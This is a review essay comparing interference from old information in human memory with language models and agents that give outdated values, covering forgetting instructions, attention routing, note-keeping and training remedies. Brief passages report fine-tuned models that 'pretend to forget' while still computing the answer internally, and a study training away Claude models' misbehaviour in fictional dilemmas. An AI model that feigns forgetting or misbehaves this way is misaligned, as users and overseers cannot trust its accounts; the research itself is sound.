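Old information can also survive in related text that nobody deleted. *MemCut* (2026) tests this with 456 invented secrets in the long-term memory of AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. The researchers designed each secret to leave a trail of related evidence. After they deleted the statement of the secret and ten further passages chosen by a language model, a model that read the remaining evidence could still recover 39 to 76 per cent of the secrets. Information that was not designed this way, such as an outdated delivery route, may be easier to remove. The test also measures whether a model can work out a secret when asked, which matters less for interference than whether it gives an old value by mistake.

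The main disadvantage of deletion is that the old material may still be useful. A programmer who clears every mention of `applymap` from a conversation will have to put it back to repair a script for an old version of pandas.

### How people forget on instruction

In the two-list experiments behind prediction 7, people told they can forget the first list recall less of it and more of the second. Kliegl and Bäuml compare the instruction to hearing that a friend has moved, which makes the old address useless.

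Psychologists first explained the effect by proposing that people who expect a test on the first list keep rehearsing it while they study the second, while people told they can forget it don't. But less rehearsal should also make the first list harder to recognise, and Kliegl and Bäuml report that the instruction to forget doesn't affect recognition tests. Robert Bjork and colleagues therefore proposed that the instruction blocks access to the first list, a process they called retrieval inhibition. Geiselman, Bjork and Fishman (1983) provided early evidence for this account.

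Bjork and Bjork (1996), in *Continuing Influences of To-Be-Forgotten Information*, argue that people need some way to stop outdated information from interfering. They conclude that the old information becomes harder to recall but stays at essentially full strength on other tests, such as recognising a word or completing it from a few letters. In Tulving and Pearlstone's terms, it remains available but is less accessible.

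In 2014, Sara Festini and Patricia Reuter-Lorenz reported that the instruction to forget also reduced proactive interference in working memory, which holds information for only a few seconds. Their study was one reason Wang and Sun tried similar instructions on language models.

### Telling a model to forget

In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun tested five additions to their streams of updates for 46 keys, usually placing each addition near the end, after most of the old values.

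- "Forget" told the model to forget all the previous updates to a particular key.
- "Focus" told it to pay close attention to the updates that followed.
- "New session" announced that one stream of text had ended and another was beginning.
- "Self-assessment" asked the model to work out which part of the text mattered before it answered.
- "Closed exchange" imitated a finished conversation. A user asked for the current values, an assistant replied with made-up ones, and the user then sent the remaining updates as a new task.

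The first four had little effect. At 100 updates per key, the instruction to forget raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points. Self-assessment helped none of the models. Both made GPT-4.1-mini worse. People respond better, even to a warning as vague as Luchins's "Don't be blind".

The instruction to forget did change which mistakes the models made. In a test with 20 updates per key, wrong answers clustered around the instruction, and models often gave a value from just before it. This didn't happen for keys without the instruction. The instruction repeated the key next to its old values, which may have made those values easier to find.

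The closed exchange helped every model that Wang and Sun tested. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash was as accurate at 150 updates per key as it normally was at 30 to 45. This was a large improvement but not a full reset. The exchange came 120 updates before the end of the stream, so fewer than three updates per key followed it on average. If the model had ignored everything before the exchange, it should have been about as accurate as it normally was at three updates per key.

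The "new session" sentence conveyed the same message as the closed exchange but hardly helped, probably because models learn from conversations in which people usually move on once a question is answered. The form of a completed exchange therefore influences them more than a sentence does. Wang and Sun compare the effect of the closed exchange to the way people shut out old material. But the closed exchange makes the model pay less attention to everything before it, including facts the user may still need, while people in the two-list experiments can forget one list and keep the other.

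At least for models from before May 2025, these results count against prediction 7, that telling a model to disregard the old rule helps. They don't quite settle it, because the comparison prompts had nothing inserted, rather than a neutral sentence of the same length.

### Requests to forget in newer models

*Do LLMs Forget What They Should?* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced ICF-Bench, a set of about 2,000 dialogues that test whether a model can ignore some information in its prompt and still use the rest. Models did well when there was nothing to ignore and much worse when there was. Models with better memory were not better at forgetting, so an ordinary memory test does not predict this ability well.

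Guo and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on the part of ICF-Bench that contains instructions to forget. An automatic check flagged 918 of its 933 answers for repeating the forbidden content. In some of them, the model repeated the content and then promised to withhold it. Because the check made mistakes, the researchers left this result out of their main comparison.

*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models on 50 long dialogues in which a user reveals personal facts and later asks the assistant to forget or replace some of them. Each dialogue has a second version without these requests. For requests to forget, a model gets credit only if it can give the fact in the second version and says that the fact is unavailable in the original. Otherwise, a model that never took in the fact would seem to have forgotten it.

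With the whole dialogue in the prompt, GPT-5.6-Luna succeeded on 27 per cent of the questions and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 54 per cent. But on questions about facts that nobody had asked it to forget, DeepSeek scored only 46 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-5.6-Luna. In most of these failures DeepSeek responded that it didn't have the information, so it had become less likely to answer any question rather than forgetting the right facts.

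Requests to replace a fact worked better. They come closest to the A-B, A-D design, because the user gives a new value for the same item. Xie and colleagues tested the two models with the full dialogue and also with six systems that store notes between conversations. Every combination of model and setup gave the new value at least 62 per cent of the time. So a user who wants an assistant to stop using an old address should probably give it the new one instead of only asking it to forget. Trick questions could often still extract the old value, which matters for privacy but doesn't show that the value interferes with ordinary answers.

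Systems that store notes can carry old information into a new conversation. Xie and colleagues asked every question in a new session, but one such system, Mem0, succeeded on under 9 per cent of them with GPT-5.6-Luna. When it failed, it usually repeated the facts that the user had asked it to forget. Another system saved the request to forget as an additional note and deleted nothing.

*Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) reports that fine-tuning taught models to follow a plain request to forget a fact, which they had not done before. The fine-tuned models still worked out the answer in their earlier layers and switched to saying they had forgotten only at the last one. The paper calls this pretending to forget. It resembles directed forgetting in people, which also leaves the old information in memory.

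An ignored fact can still influence a model's answers after such training. In *Tell Me What To Learn* (2026), researchers trained models to learn some of a user's preferences and ignore others. Of the answers one model gave that differed from those it would have given without any memory of the user, 59.5 per cent matched the preference it was supposed to ignore, compared with 33.3 per cent expected by chance. This influence isn't inevitable, since a model with a different kind of memory could also follow instructions about what to learn and ignore, but showed no such bias.

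### Redirected attention

People seem to drop some outdated items automatically as new ones arrive, a process psychologists call gating. Deliberately redirecting attention is harder, as the chess players' eye movements showed. In an open model, researchers can change attention directly.

Guo and colleagues did this with an adjustment they call routing. A program first finds the current value and the old values in the prompt. It then adds an amount β to the attention scores of the current value and subtracts the same amount from those of the old values:

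new score = s + β for the current value

new score = s − β for each old value

Attention depends on the exponential of the score, so this multiplies the ratio of attention on the current value to attention on the old ones by exp(2β). If a current value outscores each of ten old values by 2, it gets 42 per cent of the attention the eleven values share. With β = 1, its share rises to 85 per cent.

The researchers changed only some of the model's parallel attention operations, and only at the point where it begins its answer. In five models they chose β separately for each prompt, making no change if enough attention was already on the current value. In the other two they used a fixed β. They chose the settings on 240 of the preference dialogues and tested them on the other 960. For comparison, they inserted a reminder of the current value just before the question, without changing attention.

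| Model | Choice of β | Correct originally | Correct with routing | Correct with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | per prompt | 16% | 95% | 99% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | per prompt | 28% | 93% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | per prompt | 42% | 89% | 65% |
| Mistral-7B | per prompt | 5% | 81% | 98% |
| Gemma-2-9B | per prompt | 47% | 92% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | fixed | 38% | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | fixed | 41% | 42% | 99% |

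With β chosen for each prompt, routing raised accuracy by 45 to 79 percentage points and kept at least 98 per cent of the answers that were already right. Applying it to random positions in the prompt made almost no difference, and reversing it lowered accuracy. These results are good evidence that attention to old values helps cause the errors, including in Llama-3.1-8B, where attention had differed little between right and wrong answers.

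Routing is seriously limited as a practical remedy because the program that finds the current value could give it directly to the user. The program also relies on the fixed phrases in these dialogues and wouldn't work on ordinary conversation. The experiment shows that a model can use the right value once something else has identified it, but leaves open how to identify it.

Some of the improvement may also come from resolving the ambiguity of the "still thinking about" remark. The program always ignores that remark, so routing makes the model follow the researchers' interpretation.

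The reminder also requires knowing the answer in advance, but anyone who can edit a prompt can use it. It worked better than routing in the Qwen models and Mistral, and worse in the Llama models and Gemma. The Llama models still got about a third of the questions wrong, even though the prompt stated the answer just before the question. A reminder repeats the current value but leaves all the old ones in place.

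Routing requires access to a model's internal activity, so users of GPT-5 or Claude can't apply it. Like deletion, it can't remove an old rule learned in training.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy in people | Effect in people | Counterpart in models | Effect in models | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to a new category | Recall recovers | Put old values under a different name | GPT-4o went from 3 to 36 correct out of 36 | Someone has to separate old from new beforehand |
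| Give a specific cue at recall | Recall recovers even after a small change of category | Say in the question which statements count | GPT-4o rose from 80% to 89%; Qwen2.5-7B fell from 12% to 7% | The wording may draw a model to old values |
| None | – | Replace the history with the current state | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 made no errors on 40 questions | Someone has to work out the state, and history that is still needed is lost |
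| Instruction to forget | People recall less of the old list and more of the new one | Tell the model to forget earlier updates | Accuracy rose by under 10 points at 100 updates | Errors cluster near the instruction |
| None | – | Imitate a finished exchange | Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it had at 30 to 45 | The model also neglects earlier facts that still matter |
| Selective attention | Outdated items seem to drop out automatically | Shift attention to the current value | Accuracy rose by 45 to 79 points in five models | Needs internal access and a program that knows the answer |
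| None | – | Repeat the current value before the question | Seven models scored 65% to 99% | Something has to identify the current value first |

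## Remedies while the new rule is being learned: spacing, testing, noticing the change and sleep

A better prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so replacing an old rule stored there requires training. People can also protect new learning while they acquire it by spacing out their practice, testing themselves, noticing what has changed, and sleeping. Some AI agents write and revise notes between conversations, and researchers have tried several similar remedies on those notes.

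### Spaced practice

In 1964 Geoffrey Keppel tested people's memory for the fourth in a series of lists. Some had practised it in sessions at least a day apart and others in one go. A day after practice ended, the spaced group retained 89 per cent of the list and the other group about 31 per cent. After eight days the figures were 72 and 7 per cent.

Few remedies for interference have such a large effect. But spacing also helps with material that has no competitor, so these figures don't show how much of the gain came from reduced interference. In 2006, Nicholas Cepeda and colleagues found 14 studies that compared gaps of less than three hours between study sessions with gaps of a day or more, and that tested learners at least a day later. The longer gap was better in all of them. If a learner's setting drifts over time, as Mensink and Raaijmakers assume, spaced sessions link the new answer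 to several settings, which makes it more likely that one of them resembles the setting at the test.

A model's closest equivalent to a gap is training on something else. Developers already mix tasks in fine-tuning (interleaving) or use replay, which repeats old material. Replay reduced the damage from fine-tuning in OLMo-1B, but it protects old learning from being disrupted by new learning. If the replayed text includes old pandas scripts, the model gets more practice with `applymap` while it is supposed to be learning `map`.

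Spacing the new rule would mean spreading the same `map` examples across a longer period of training. Nobody seems to have tested this with a rule that replaces an old one, and it might not help. Suppose each batch of `map` examples adds one unit of strength, and each stretch of other training between batches removes a tenth of the strength so far. Ten batches in a row leave the new name with a strength of 10. Ten spaced batches leave it with

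1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹ ≈ 6.5

Later training then weakens both by the same proportion, so the unspaced version stays stronger, which is the reverse of what happens in people. Spacing could still work better if the model learns more from a batch after partly forgetting the name. This is plausible because training raises a token's score more when the model gives that token a lower probability.

A fair experiment would give both schedules the same amount of other training between the last `map` batch and the test. Otherwise the spaced schedule could do better merely because its practice was more recent. Until someone runs this experiment, spacing the new rule is an untested remedy. Replay works for the opposite problem, in which new training erases what the model learned earlier.

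### Tests between lists

In 2008 Karl Szpunar and colleagues had people study five lists of words. One group took a test after every list, while the others restudied the first four lists or did mathematics problems instead. *Enhancing learning and retrieval of new information* (Yang, Potts and Shanks, 2018) reports that the tested group recalled about twice as many words from the fifth list as the other groups. The other groups mistakenly recalled about ten times as many words from earlier lists.

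The benefit may not last, because proactive interference usually grows with delay, and Yang and colleagues found no study that had waited more than five minutes between the last list and its test. The benefit may also be unreliable. *The Effect of Forward Testing as a Function of Test Occasions* (Sohlberg, Olsson and Gander, 2021) compared testing with restudying in 94 people who learned names for faces. Testing reduced intrusions from earlier lists but did not help people recall more of the right names. The participants were divided among six conditions, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

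Szpunar's lists also contained different words, so people never had to learn a new answer to an old cue. Testing can backfire when the cue stays the same. In an experiment by Bridgid Finn and Henry Roediger that Sohlberg and colleagues describe, people learned names for faces and later learned the same people's occupations. A day later, those who had been tested on the names remembered fewer occupations than those who had restudied the names. The occupations didn't replace the names, but this task is still closer to learning a renamed function than studying separate word lists is.

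Part of the benefit of testing seems to come from effort. When people could study for as long as they liked, they spent less time on each new list unless they had been taking tests. In another experiment, a warning that a test was coming improved recall and reduced intrusions even in people who hadn't taken the earlier tests. A training program processes the last example as thoroughly as the first, so there is no lapse of effort to correct.

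Testing a model between batches of fine-tuning doesn't affect what it learns next, because answering questions doesn't change its weights. If developers also trained the model on its answers, a test on the old material would give it more practice with `applymap`, which might make the new name harder to learn.

Szpunar proposed another explanation that applies better to prompts. A test may change the learner's mental setting and so separate the lists before it from those after it. Wang and Sun's imitation of a finished conversation, which helped every model they tried, may separate old updates from new ones in a similar way. Testing has no true counterpart in fine-tuning, and the imitated conversation can't have helped through recall of the right answers, because the assistant's answers in it were made up.

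### Remembering that something changed

Larry Jacoby and Christopher Wahlheim proposed that old learning can help new learning if people notice the change and remember it later. *Remembering change* (Hertel, Wahlheim and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 36 students. The old and new versions of some word pairs formed a connected scene, such as porch–light followed by porch–moth. Others, such as porch–swing followed by porch–moth, had no obvious connection.

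When students remembered the change and recalled the old word, their odds of recalling the new word were 7.0 times those for control pairs if the old and new words were connected, and 2.2 times if they weren't. When they didn't recall the old word, the odds were about a quarter of those for control pairs, whether or not the words were connected.

These comparisons can't show that remembering the change caused the benefit. A particular student might find a porch with a moth especially memorable, and so tend to recall both words. Experiments that control when people think of the old answer provide better evidence.

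In *Interference between overlapping memories is predicted by neural states during learning* (2019), Chanales, Dudukovic and colleagues taught people a picture for each word and then a new picture for the same word. Just before each question about the new picture, they flashed a picture for a fifth of a second. Flashing the old picture reduced recall more than flashing an unfamiliar one. In two further experiments, people recalled or saw the old picture immediately before studying the new one, and flashing the old picture before the question then reduced recall no more than flashing a scrambled image.

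However, people with this protection recalled fewer new pictures overall. The researchers also scanned people's brains during learning, and activity suggesting that someone was combining the two memories predicted less interference later. But on average the old picture didn't reliably slow people down in the scanner, so there was little overall interference to explain.

Memory for a change also fades. In *Test delay and change awareness moderate retroactive and proactive memory effects*, Cox, Kelley and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 320 people. Among people asked for the new word, those tested immediately remembered both the change and the old word for 47 per cent of changed pairs. After a day, the figure was 24 per cent and the odds of an intrusion had roughly doubled.

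Cox and colleagues also had some people report each change and type the old word while they studied the new list. This didn't reliably reduce intrusions from the old list the next day, and they recalled less of the new list than people who only studied it. Recalling the old word makes it easier to recall later, which helps people only if they still remember which word came second.

Correcting false news raises the same problem, because repeating a false claim might make it more familiar and therefore more believable. *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* reports that later studies failed to reproduce this effect. *Recalling fake news during real news corrections can impair or enhance memory* describes an experiment in which corrections that repeated the false claim reduced its influence more than corrections that left it out. By analogy, "`map` replaces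 `applymap`" may be a better note for a programmer than "use `map`".

### Stating both rules to a model

The counterpart in fine-tuning is training text that names the old rule along with its replacement. This could be tested by training one copy of a model on such text and another on the same amount of text that gives only the new rule. Some indirect evidence suggests that naming the old rule helps. The outdated functions that Liu and colleagues found easier to train away were those whose deprecation notices could already have been in the models' original training data.

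*TASK Memory* (2026) tested the idea more directly in agents' stored notes. In one test, an agent stored 100 facts and then received revisions of 50 of them. When the agent's own model judged which facts replaced which and the system linked them, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on revised facts rose from 33 to 79 per cent, and the share of answers that gave the old value fell from 53 to 9 per cent.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the same links eliminated old values but lowered accuracy from 70 to 59 per cent. When the system also adjusted the model's internal activity, the links raised accuracy from 41 to 96 per cent. Preventing reversion is therefore not enough if the model can't retrieve the new fact.

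*Ground Truth First* (2026) uses a design closer to the corrections of false news. Its notes keep an outdated record but mark it as replaced, and the new record mentions the old value. Two systems built this way correctly answered 120 and 121 of 123 questions about updated facts. There was no version that omitted the old value, so we can't tell how much mentioning it helped. The change-tracking also mistakenly filed a permanent allergy as the user's current state of health, then replaced it with a passing cold.

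Showing a model the old and new values together lowers its accuracy if nothing shows how they are related. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), two Qwen models received the latest statement of a fact along with other statements from memory. Replacing an unrelated statement with an outdated one made both models less accurate, and every answer that became wrong gave the outdated value. But many of these values also matched common knowledge, so the models may have drawn on their weights as well as the prompt.

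Explicitly marking an old value as replaced reduces its influence but doesn't remove it. *Lost with a Map* compares prompts in which the same two values appear in the same places and only a final cue shows whether the earlier one still holds. Blocking attention to the earlier value lowered its log odds against the other value by 14.7 when it was current and by 6.3 when the cue had marked it as replaced. The cue weakened the earlier value's influence in all eight models, but on average more than two-fifths of that influence remained.

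A model might also learn the general skill of keeping facts up to date. In *Supersede*, Patel (2026) tested agents that had to rewrite a 300-character note after each conversation and later answer from the note alone. On 78 questions about facts that had changed, GPT-5.4 was right 92 per cent of the time with the full conversations and 77 per cent with its notes. Patel attributes most errors to notes that had lost the fact or kept its old value. For example, when asked where someone called Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 replied that it had no information about her, which shows lost information rather than an intrusion of the old fact.

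Patel then trained Qwen2.5-3B on 2,000 invented series of conversations in which a fact changed, rewarding it for giving the current value. Its score on the same 78 questions rose from 7 to 13. This is weak evidence because it comes from one training run and a net gain of only six answers. If the model gained seven answers and lost one, for example, the difference would not be statistically significant by the usual standard. The training also didn't penalize old values, so the model may have learned to take better notes rather than to favor current values over old ones. Testing it on facts that never changed would help distinguish these explanations.

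Recording which old rule each new rule replaced is effective in stored notes, at least when the system identifies the changes correctly. Including both the old and new rules in training text is promising but untested.

### Sleep and repeated rewriting

The best-known evidence that sleep protects against interference concerns the retroactive kind. In 2006 Jeffrey Ellenbogen and colleagues had people learn word pairs and then either sleep or stay awake. Shortly before the test, everyone learned new responses to the same cues. People who had slept recalled 76 per cent of the original responses, compared with 32 per cent for those who had stayed awake. Sleep protected the old responses, which is the opposite of what someone replacing a rule wants.

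Magdalena Abel and Karl-Heinz Bäuml found in 2014 that sleep can also reduce proactive interference. Their participants learned both lists and took the test 12 hours later, after a night's sleep or a day awake. Sleep reduced proactive and retroactive interference by about the same amount. Earlier research had found no such effect on proactive interference, so the evidence for this benefit is weaker. Abel and Bäuml suggest that the brain reactivates memories during sleep and makes them more stable. If so, sleeping before learning the new rule may strengthen only the old one.

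*Learning to Forget* presents SleepGate, a method by Ying Xie that takes sleep as its model. A small network gives each earlier entry in the prompt a retention score r between 0 and 1, with low scores for values it takes to be outdated. The program then reads the prompt a second time with adjusted attention scores:

new attention score = old attention score + β log r

This multiplies the entry's weight by r to the power β before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. Xie set β to 5. The full design can also merge and delete entries, but the experiment left those steps out. The experiment used a tiny model with about 793,000 parameters, trained from scratch to give the latest value of one key.

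| Values given in turn | Correct with SleepGate | Old value with SleepGate | Correct in the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.5% | 0% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 0% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| 15 | 73.5% | 23.5% | 3.0% |
| 30 | 16.5% | 62.0% | 2.5% |

The large gap between the two models is misleading because the ordinary model had failed to learn the task even without interference. It was right only 8 per cent of the time when the prompt gave a single value. The decline in SleepGate's own results is more informative. It handled ten values well, but with 30 it gave an old value most of the time.

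Xie suggests that many old entries may each keep a little attention and together outweigh the current one. The formula makes this unlikely if the scores are as low as intended. With r at 0.01, an entry keeps one ten-billionth of its weight, so 29 such entries make almost no difference. With r at 0.5, an entry keeps 1/32 of its weight, and 29 of them together nearly match the current value. The network must therefore have scored many old entries too high, which supports Xie's other explanation, that the network couldn't distinguish so many similar entries.

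SleepGate doesn't change the model's weights when it runs. It is closer to the attention routing that Guo and colleagues tested, except that a trained network locates the old values instead of a program.

Agents that condense their experience into notes come closer to consolidation, but repeated condensing can make the notes worse. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles it had already solved without notes, and had it update its notes after each puzzle. By the tenth round, it solved 53 per cent of the same puzzles. With notes written in a single pass from the same solutions, it still solved 100 per cent.

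The fall from 100 per cent overstates the damage, because the researchers chose puzzles the model had already solved, and some of those successes may have been lucky. In a larger, fairer test of 33 puzzles and ten runs, average accuracy still fell substantially, from 58.5 per cent without notes to 38.5 per cent after ten rounds of rewriting.

Newer models did better at first and then declined too. Given full control of its notes for 400 steps, GPT-5.5 rose from 78 to 80 per cent and then fell to 68. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40 to 58 per cent and then fell to 48, still better than without notes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that the notes merged lessons from different kinds of puzzle and left out when each lesson applied. Early mistakes may also have shaped later rewrites, which would be a kind of proactive interference. But no rule changed during the experiment, so most of the damage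 was probably distortion.

A model that edits its notes one fact at a time may instead delete facts that a new statement doesn't affect. *StaleBench* (2026) tested a method in which a model checks the five stored facts closest to each new statement and keeps, rewrites or deletes each one. Only 1.3 per cent of the resulting answers gave an old value. But because of mistaken deletions, the notes retrieved for the question held no version of the fact, old or new, for 13.3 per cent of facts.

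Sleep has no proven counterpart in models. SleepGate works up to a point, but for a reason unrelated to consolidation. Repeatedly rewriting records often does harm, so it seems safer to keep the originals and condense them only occasionally. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues let agents choose, the agents mostly kept the original records and were about twice as accurate as agents forced to condense them.

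### Weakening the old rule first

If an old answer blocks a new one, weakening the old answer before teaching the new one might help. People can do this to some extent by waiting, since a gap between learning two lists generally reduces proactive interference. The old answer may later regain strength, an effect called spontaneous recovery.

Shiwen Ni and colleagues proposed a version for language models in 2023, called *Forgetting before Learning*. They first trained a model further on the old facts and recorded how its weights changed. They then moved the original weights in the opposite direction:

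weakened weights = original weights − λ × (weights after training on old facts − original weights)

Here λ sets how far to move. Finally, they fine-tuned the weakened model on the new facts. It learned them better than a model fine-tuned directly on them, with both full fine-tuning and LoRA adapters.

The result fits the idea that the old answers had interfered with the new ones. One could test whether the benefit depends on weakening those particular answers by subtracting a change of the same size learned from unrelated facts. Wang's experiments with redefined words are a reason for caution, because in them a weaker old answer was not enough to restore the new one.

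A partial reset is less selective. Dohare and colleagues found that their networks gradually lost the ability to learn new image pairs, and prevented this by continually resetting a small number of little-used units to random starting values. In 2023 Yihong Chen and colleagues pretrained a language model while repeatedly resetting its token embeddings, the numbers that represent each token. Models trained this way adapted to new languages faster and did better when they had little text to learn from.

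Dohare's resets restore a network's general ability to learn, and Chen's accustom the rest of the model to working with new embeddings, so neither method targets a particular old rule. Weakening specific old facts does help on tests of the new ones, but a developer would also want to know whether the old answers return after further training.

### Training in varied situations

Renewal also suggests teaching the new rule in many settings, so that fewer remain where the old one can return. The evidence from animals is mixed. Lisa Gunther and colleagues reported in 1998 that rats showed less renewed fear after extinction in several boxes instead of one, but Bouton and colleagues found no such benefit in 2006.

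The main evidence for language models comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), in which Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. Training on dilemmas much like those in the test improved the models' scores on it but not their behaviour in separate audits. Training them to advise people facing ethical dilemmas worked better and nearly eliminated the misbehaviour on the test, although giving advice is quite different from acting in a dilemma. Stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did documents explaining how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and why.

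The more successful training may have worked partly because it also explained why some actions are better than others, and not only because it was more varied. A model that learns reasons may be able to apply them in unfamiliar situations. Comparing equally varied training with and without the explanations would separate the two effects. Slocum and colleagues' experiments with false beliefs isolate variety better. In those experiments, less varied documents produced weaker belief in an absurd claim but made little difference for plausible ones. Variety may therefore matter most when the old answer is strong.

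To teach a model to write `map` instead of `applymap`, a developer could train it on a mix of short scripts, long projects, bug reports and explanations of the change, then test it on a kind of code that the mix didn't include. If it wrote `applymap` less often than a model trained on the same number of examples that were all similar scripts, variety would have reduced reversion. Varied training works for general conduct and for some new beliefs, but its effect on a replaced rule in an unfamiliar setting is untested.

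## Where people and models differ

Most of the comparisons so far have been between an experiment on people and a different experiment on models. A few studies compare people and models more directly by giving models a task that psychologists designed for people.

### First values and last values

*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* measures both directions of interference with the same prompts. The researchers gave 39 models streams in which each of 46 categories, such as "visual art", took between 3 and 300 values in turn. They then asked for either the first value in every category, to measure retroactive interference, or the last, to measure proactive interference.

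On average, the models gave the first value correctly 96 per cent of the time with 50 values per category and 25 per cent of the time with 300. Accuracy on last values fell from 94 per cent with 3 values per category to 3 per cent with 300.

To compare whole curves, the researchers gave each model one score for first values and another for last values. Each score is the area under an accuracy curve:

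score = ∫ A(N) d log₁₀(N + 1), from N = 3 to N = 300

A(N) is the percentage of correct answers with N values per category. Because of the logarithm, the range from 3 to 30 values counts about as much as the range from 30 to 300. A model that made no mistakes would score 100 × log₁₀(301/4), or about 188.

| Model | Score for first values | Score for last values |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 178.4 | 170.3 |
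| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 156.1 | 120.0 |
| GPT-5 | 186.4 | 99.2 |
| o1 | 186.4 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 126.1 | 1.0 |

All 39 models scored higher on first values. The average gap was 69.5 points, or 1.73 times the standard deviation of the gaps (d = 1.73), which is very large by the usual standards.

Some of the scores are doubtful. The reasoning models o1 and o4-mini both scored 22.0. If straight lines join the levels tested, a model would get that score by always being right with 3 values per category and always wrong with 10 or more. Interference is unlikely to have wiped out o1's accuracy so suddenly, since the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 120. These two models may have run out of room to answer, as most reasoning models did at higher loads in Wang and Sun's experiments. GPT-5's score for first values also looks too high. Its reported accuracy with 300 values is 38 per cent, which would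 limit the score to about 182.

The researchers suggest that models favour first values because attention lets each token draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so early text may build up more influence. All 39 models share this feature, but the size of the gap varies widely. The seven Claude models had gaps of 8 to 38 points, while Llama 3.2 1B had one of 125. Differences in training probably account for much of this variation.

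With 3 values per category, wrong answers about the last value came mostly from early in the stream. With many more values, their average position was in the middle, so the errors aren't consistently biased towards the beginning either.

### Whether first values are easier to find

According to the paper, each stream starts with 46 pairs, one for each category, followed by updates in mixed order. A model asked for the first values can therefore copy the first 46 lines, but the last values are mixed with outdated ones. Someone reading a long stream backwards would have to read about 200 lines on average to see every category, and more than three-quarters of those lines would be outdated.

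This could explain much of the gap. In Wang and Sun's similar test, Llama 4 Maverick almost always reported last values correctly when it was asked for two of them instead of 46. A fairer design would end each stream with another block of 46 updates, one per category. If models still did worse on last values, that would be much stronger evidence of a real difference between the two kinds of interference.

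Accuracy on first values also fell as the stream grew, although those values stayed in the same place, so position doesn't explain everything. Either the later values or the extra length made the first values harder to report. Testing streams of the same length, with unrelated text in place of the updates, would show which.

### The balance in people

*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* describes the models' pattern as the reverse of the human one, in which new learning usually harms old memories more than old memories harm new learning. The researchers did not test people on their streams, so this claim depends on older experiments. They cite Underwood's 1957 paper for it, among other works, but that paper attributed most of the forgetting people show after a day to earlier learning.

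In people, the balance between old and new memories shifts with delay. In Underwood's 1948 experiment, the new list's advantage over the old one had disappeared after two days. A model answers as soon as it has read the prompt, so an immediate human test is the fairer comparison, and the claimed human pattern often holds in such tests. But those human experiments typically used two lists, not 300 values for the same cue.

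The balance also depends on what the experimenter measures. In *Beyond Retrieval Competition* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), 78 students learned two lists of pictures paired with words. Half the pictures in each list appeared in both lists, with a different word in each. At test, they saw a picture and chose between two words from the same list, so they never had to choose between a picture's old word and its new one.

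On pairs from the first list, retroactive interference made students less accurate. They were right 75 per cent of the time if the picture had returned in the second list and 81 per cent if it hadn't. On pairs from the second list, proactive interference slowed students down, and they took 2.67 seconds to respond to reused pictures, compared with 2.48 seconds for new ones. It made no reliable difference to their accuracy (75 per cent for reused pictures and 74 per cent for new ones).

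Accuracy alone would have revealed these students' retroactive interference but not their proactive interference. A test that offered the old word as a choice might have found proactive errors as well. Response speed has no close counterpart in a model that answers directly, because the model does about the same amount of computation for each token whether or not an old value competes. For such a model, the gap between the probabilities of the new and old answers is a better measure of hidden interference.

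*Semantic relatedness proactively benefits learning, memory, and interdependence across episodes* reports that old learning helps people when the old and new material are closely related in meaning, but can cause interference when the relation is weaker.

The balance between old and new information also varies in models. In these prompts, old values interfere with recall of new ones more than the reverse, but in training, new material usually disrupts old material more, through catastrophic forgetting.

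### Whether interference levels off

The models that Wang and Sun tested in 2025 for *Unable to Forget* kept getting worse as old values accumulated. In people, they write, interference levels off, so further old items do little extra harm. They credit the finding about people to Oberauer and Vockenberg's *Updating of working memory* (2009).

Human interference levels off in some tasks. In the Brown-Peterson task, according to *When Does Episodic Memory Contribute to Performance in Tests of Working Memory?*, it builds up over four or five trials and comes mainly from the last three or four. But old material can interfere for longer when people learn whole lists. Bugelski found intrusions from the first of ten lists.

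Oberauer and Vockenberg's task was also very different from the one Wang and Sun gave to models. People remembered several letters or patterns in different places on a screen and replaced them up to 20 times per trial. They made a replacement faster if the new item had been in the same place before than if it had been somewhere else. This speed difference shows that replaced items left traces in memory, but not whether accuracy stops falling after many updates.

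Vockenberg (2006), in *Updating of Representations in Working Memory*, describes closely related experiments. In one, 12 students got every final letter right on 97 per cent of trials when they tracked two letters, and on 72 per cent when they tracked five. Wang and Sun's main test had 46 keys, far too many for a person to track if they saw each update once and couldn't look back. Any human plateau therefore comes from much easier tasks.

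*Working Memory Capacity as a Determinant of Proactive Interference and Auditory Distraction* describes a closer human counterpart. People see a block of four words and then a block of five, and have to remember only the second block. They are then tested with a category name as the cue. If both blocks contain a word from that category, people recall the new word less often and tend to produce the old one. The category works like a key and the words like its values, but each key has only one old value. Repeating the task with three, ten and thirty old words per category, and giving models the same lists, would show whether the human and model curves really differ in shape.

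Wang and Sun suggest that people reach a plateau because they detach outdated items from their cues before storing new ones. *Removal of Information from Working Memory* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Oberauer, 2013) introduced a way to measure such removal separately from the rest of updating. The traces that Oberauer and Vockenberg found suggest that the removal is incomplete. *Control of interference during working memory updating* (Szmalec, Verbruggen and colleagues, 2011) found in four experiments that constant updating can also leave people more open to proactive interference, because it keeps them from linking items firmly to their contexts.

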